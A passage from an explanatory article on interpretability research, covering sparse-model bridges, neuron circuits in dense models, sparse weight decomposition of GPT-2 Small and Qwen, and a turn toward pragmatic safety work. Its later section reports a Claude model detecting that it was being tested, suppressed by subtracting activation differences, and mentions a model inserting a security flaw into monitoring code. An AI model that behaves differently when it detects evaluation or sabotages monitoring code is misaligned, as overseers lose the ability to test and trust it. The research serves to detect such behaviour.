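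These results are preliminary, as Gao and colleagues say. They cover two tasks, and the researchers chose the channels by hand. The tests show only that the sparse model can help locate information in the dense one, such as the type of quotation mark. A steering vector might do that without a second model. To show that the dense model follows the same steps, researchers would have to disturb several stages of the circuit and check that the dense model responds at each one as the circuit predicts.

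An explanation that comes through a bridge can also be wrong in two ways. The circuit may misdescribe the sparse model, as Drori found, and the sparse model may work differently from the dense one. The second problem also affects the replacement models in the previous section. Drori's models also had bridges, but none of the published tests used them.

### Reading dense models directly

Bridges still require training a whole sparse model. The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues need no extra training, because they consist of parts that the dense model already has. In one task, a model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled separate steps, such as finding the state, and the researchers could change the answer by changing those neurons' activity.

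Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead rewrite the weights of a trained model. They replace a matrix $W$ with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can switch these units on and off like any other part of a circuit. Rewriting a matrix as a product can reduce the number of connections even when no weight stands out as unimportant enough to delete. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix of ones has 10,000 connections, but it is exactly the product of one column and one row of ones, which have 200 connections in total. Real matrices are less regular, so the product only approximates them.

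Yan and colleagues first replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Their version matched the accuracy of transcoders and other trained replacements using less than 1% as much text, and its circuits needed fewer connections to do the same tasks. Counting connections favours their method, which builds units with few connections, while transcoders are designed to have few active units. But they report that their circuits needed fewer units too. They got similar results on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but again replaced only one matrix, so they have not yet produced a readable version of a large model.

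They also replaced all 48 matrices in GPT-2 Small's attention blocks and MLPs. The errors accumulated, and the loss on new text was 3.90. Adjusting the remaining weights lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model they had trained from scratch. Their method used 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model.

We can learn little from this comparison about OpenAI's most readable models. Only about 68% of the weights in Yan and colleagues' sparse model were zero, compared with up to 99.9% in OpenAI's. The adjustment also trained the new version to predict text, not to match GPT-2's outputs, so it may predict well and still work differently from the original.

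### The turn to pragmatic work

Nanda's team has stopped trying to reverse engineer whole models, partly because a much simpler method solved a real problem. Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour and found none, but the model had detected that it was being tested. Researchers compared its internal activity on prompts that described a test with that on prompts that described a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activity while it ran. The model then seemed to stop detecting the tests, so they could measure its behaviour again.

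Researchers did not have to find a circuit for this. Nanda adds that they could not have studied this behaviour a year earlier, because models were not yet capable enough to show it. A toy model would also have been too limited to show it.

He also worries that researchers can easily fool themselves without an objective test, and that even a true finding may be useless. His team therefore starts from a goal that matters for safety and picks a measurable task on current models that should indicate progress towards it. Team members can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that would confirm they have found something. One problem he considers worthwhile is determining whether a model that put a security flaw into important monitoring code was confused or did so deliberately. Investigators could gather evidence on that without fully explaining how the model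 works.

OpenAI's team agrees that reverse engineering has been less useful so far. The team continues the work because fully explaining a model's computation would require fewer assumptions than, for example, reading the model's written reasoning, which may not stay informative. Nanda thinks ruling out deception through full reverse engineering is too narrow a goal for the field. The method in his own example has a related limit, because subtracting a difference in activity does not show whether the model can recognise a test in some other way.

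One of Gao and colleagues' proposals could combine the two programmes. They suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals, rather than making a whole leading model readable. Researchers could then follow Nanda's approach and judge the sparse model by whether it detects or explains the behaviour better than a linear probe, which takes almost no compute to fit.
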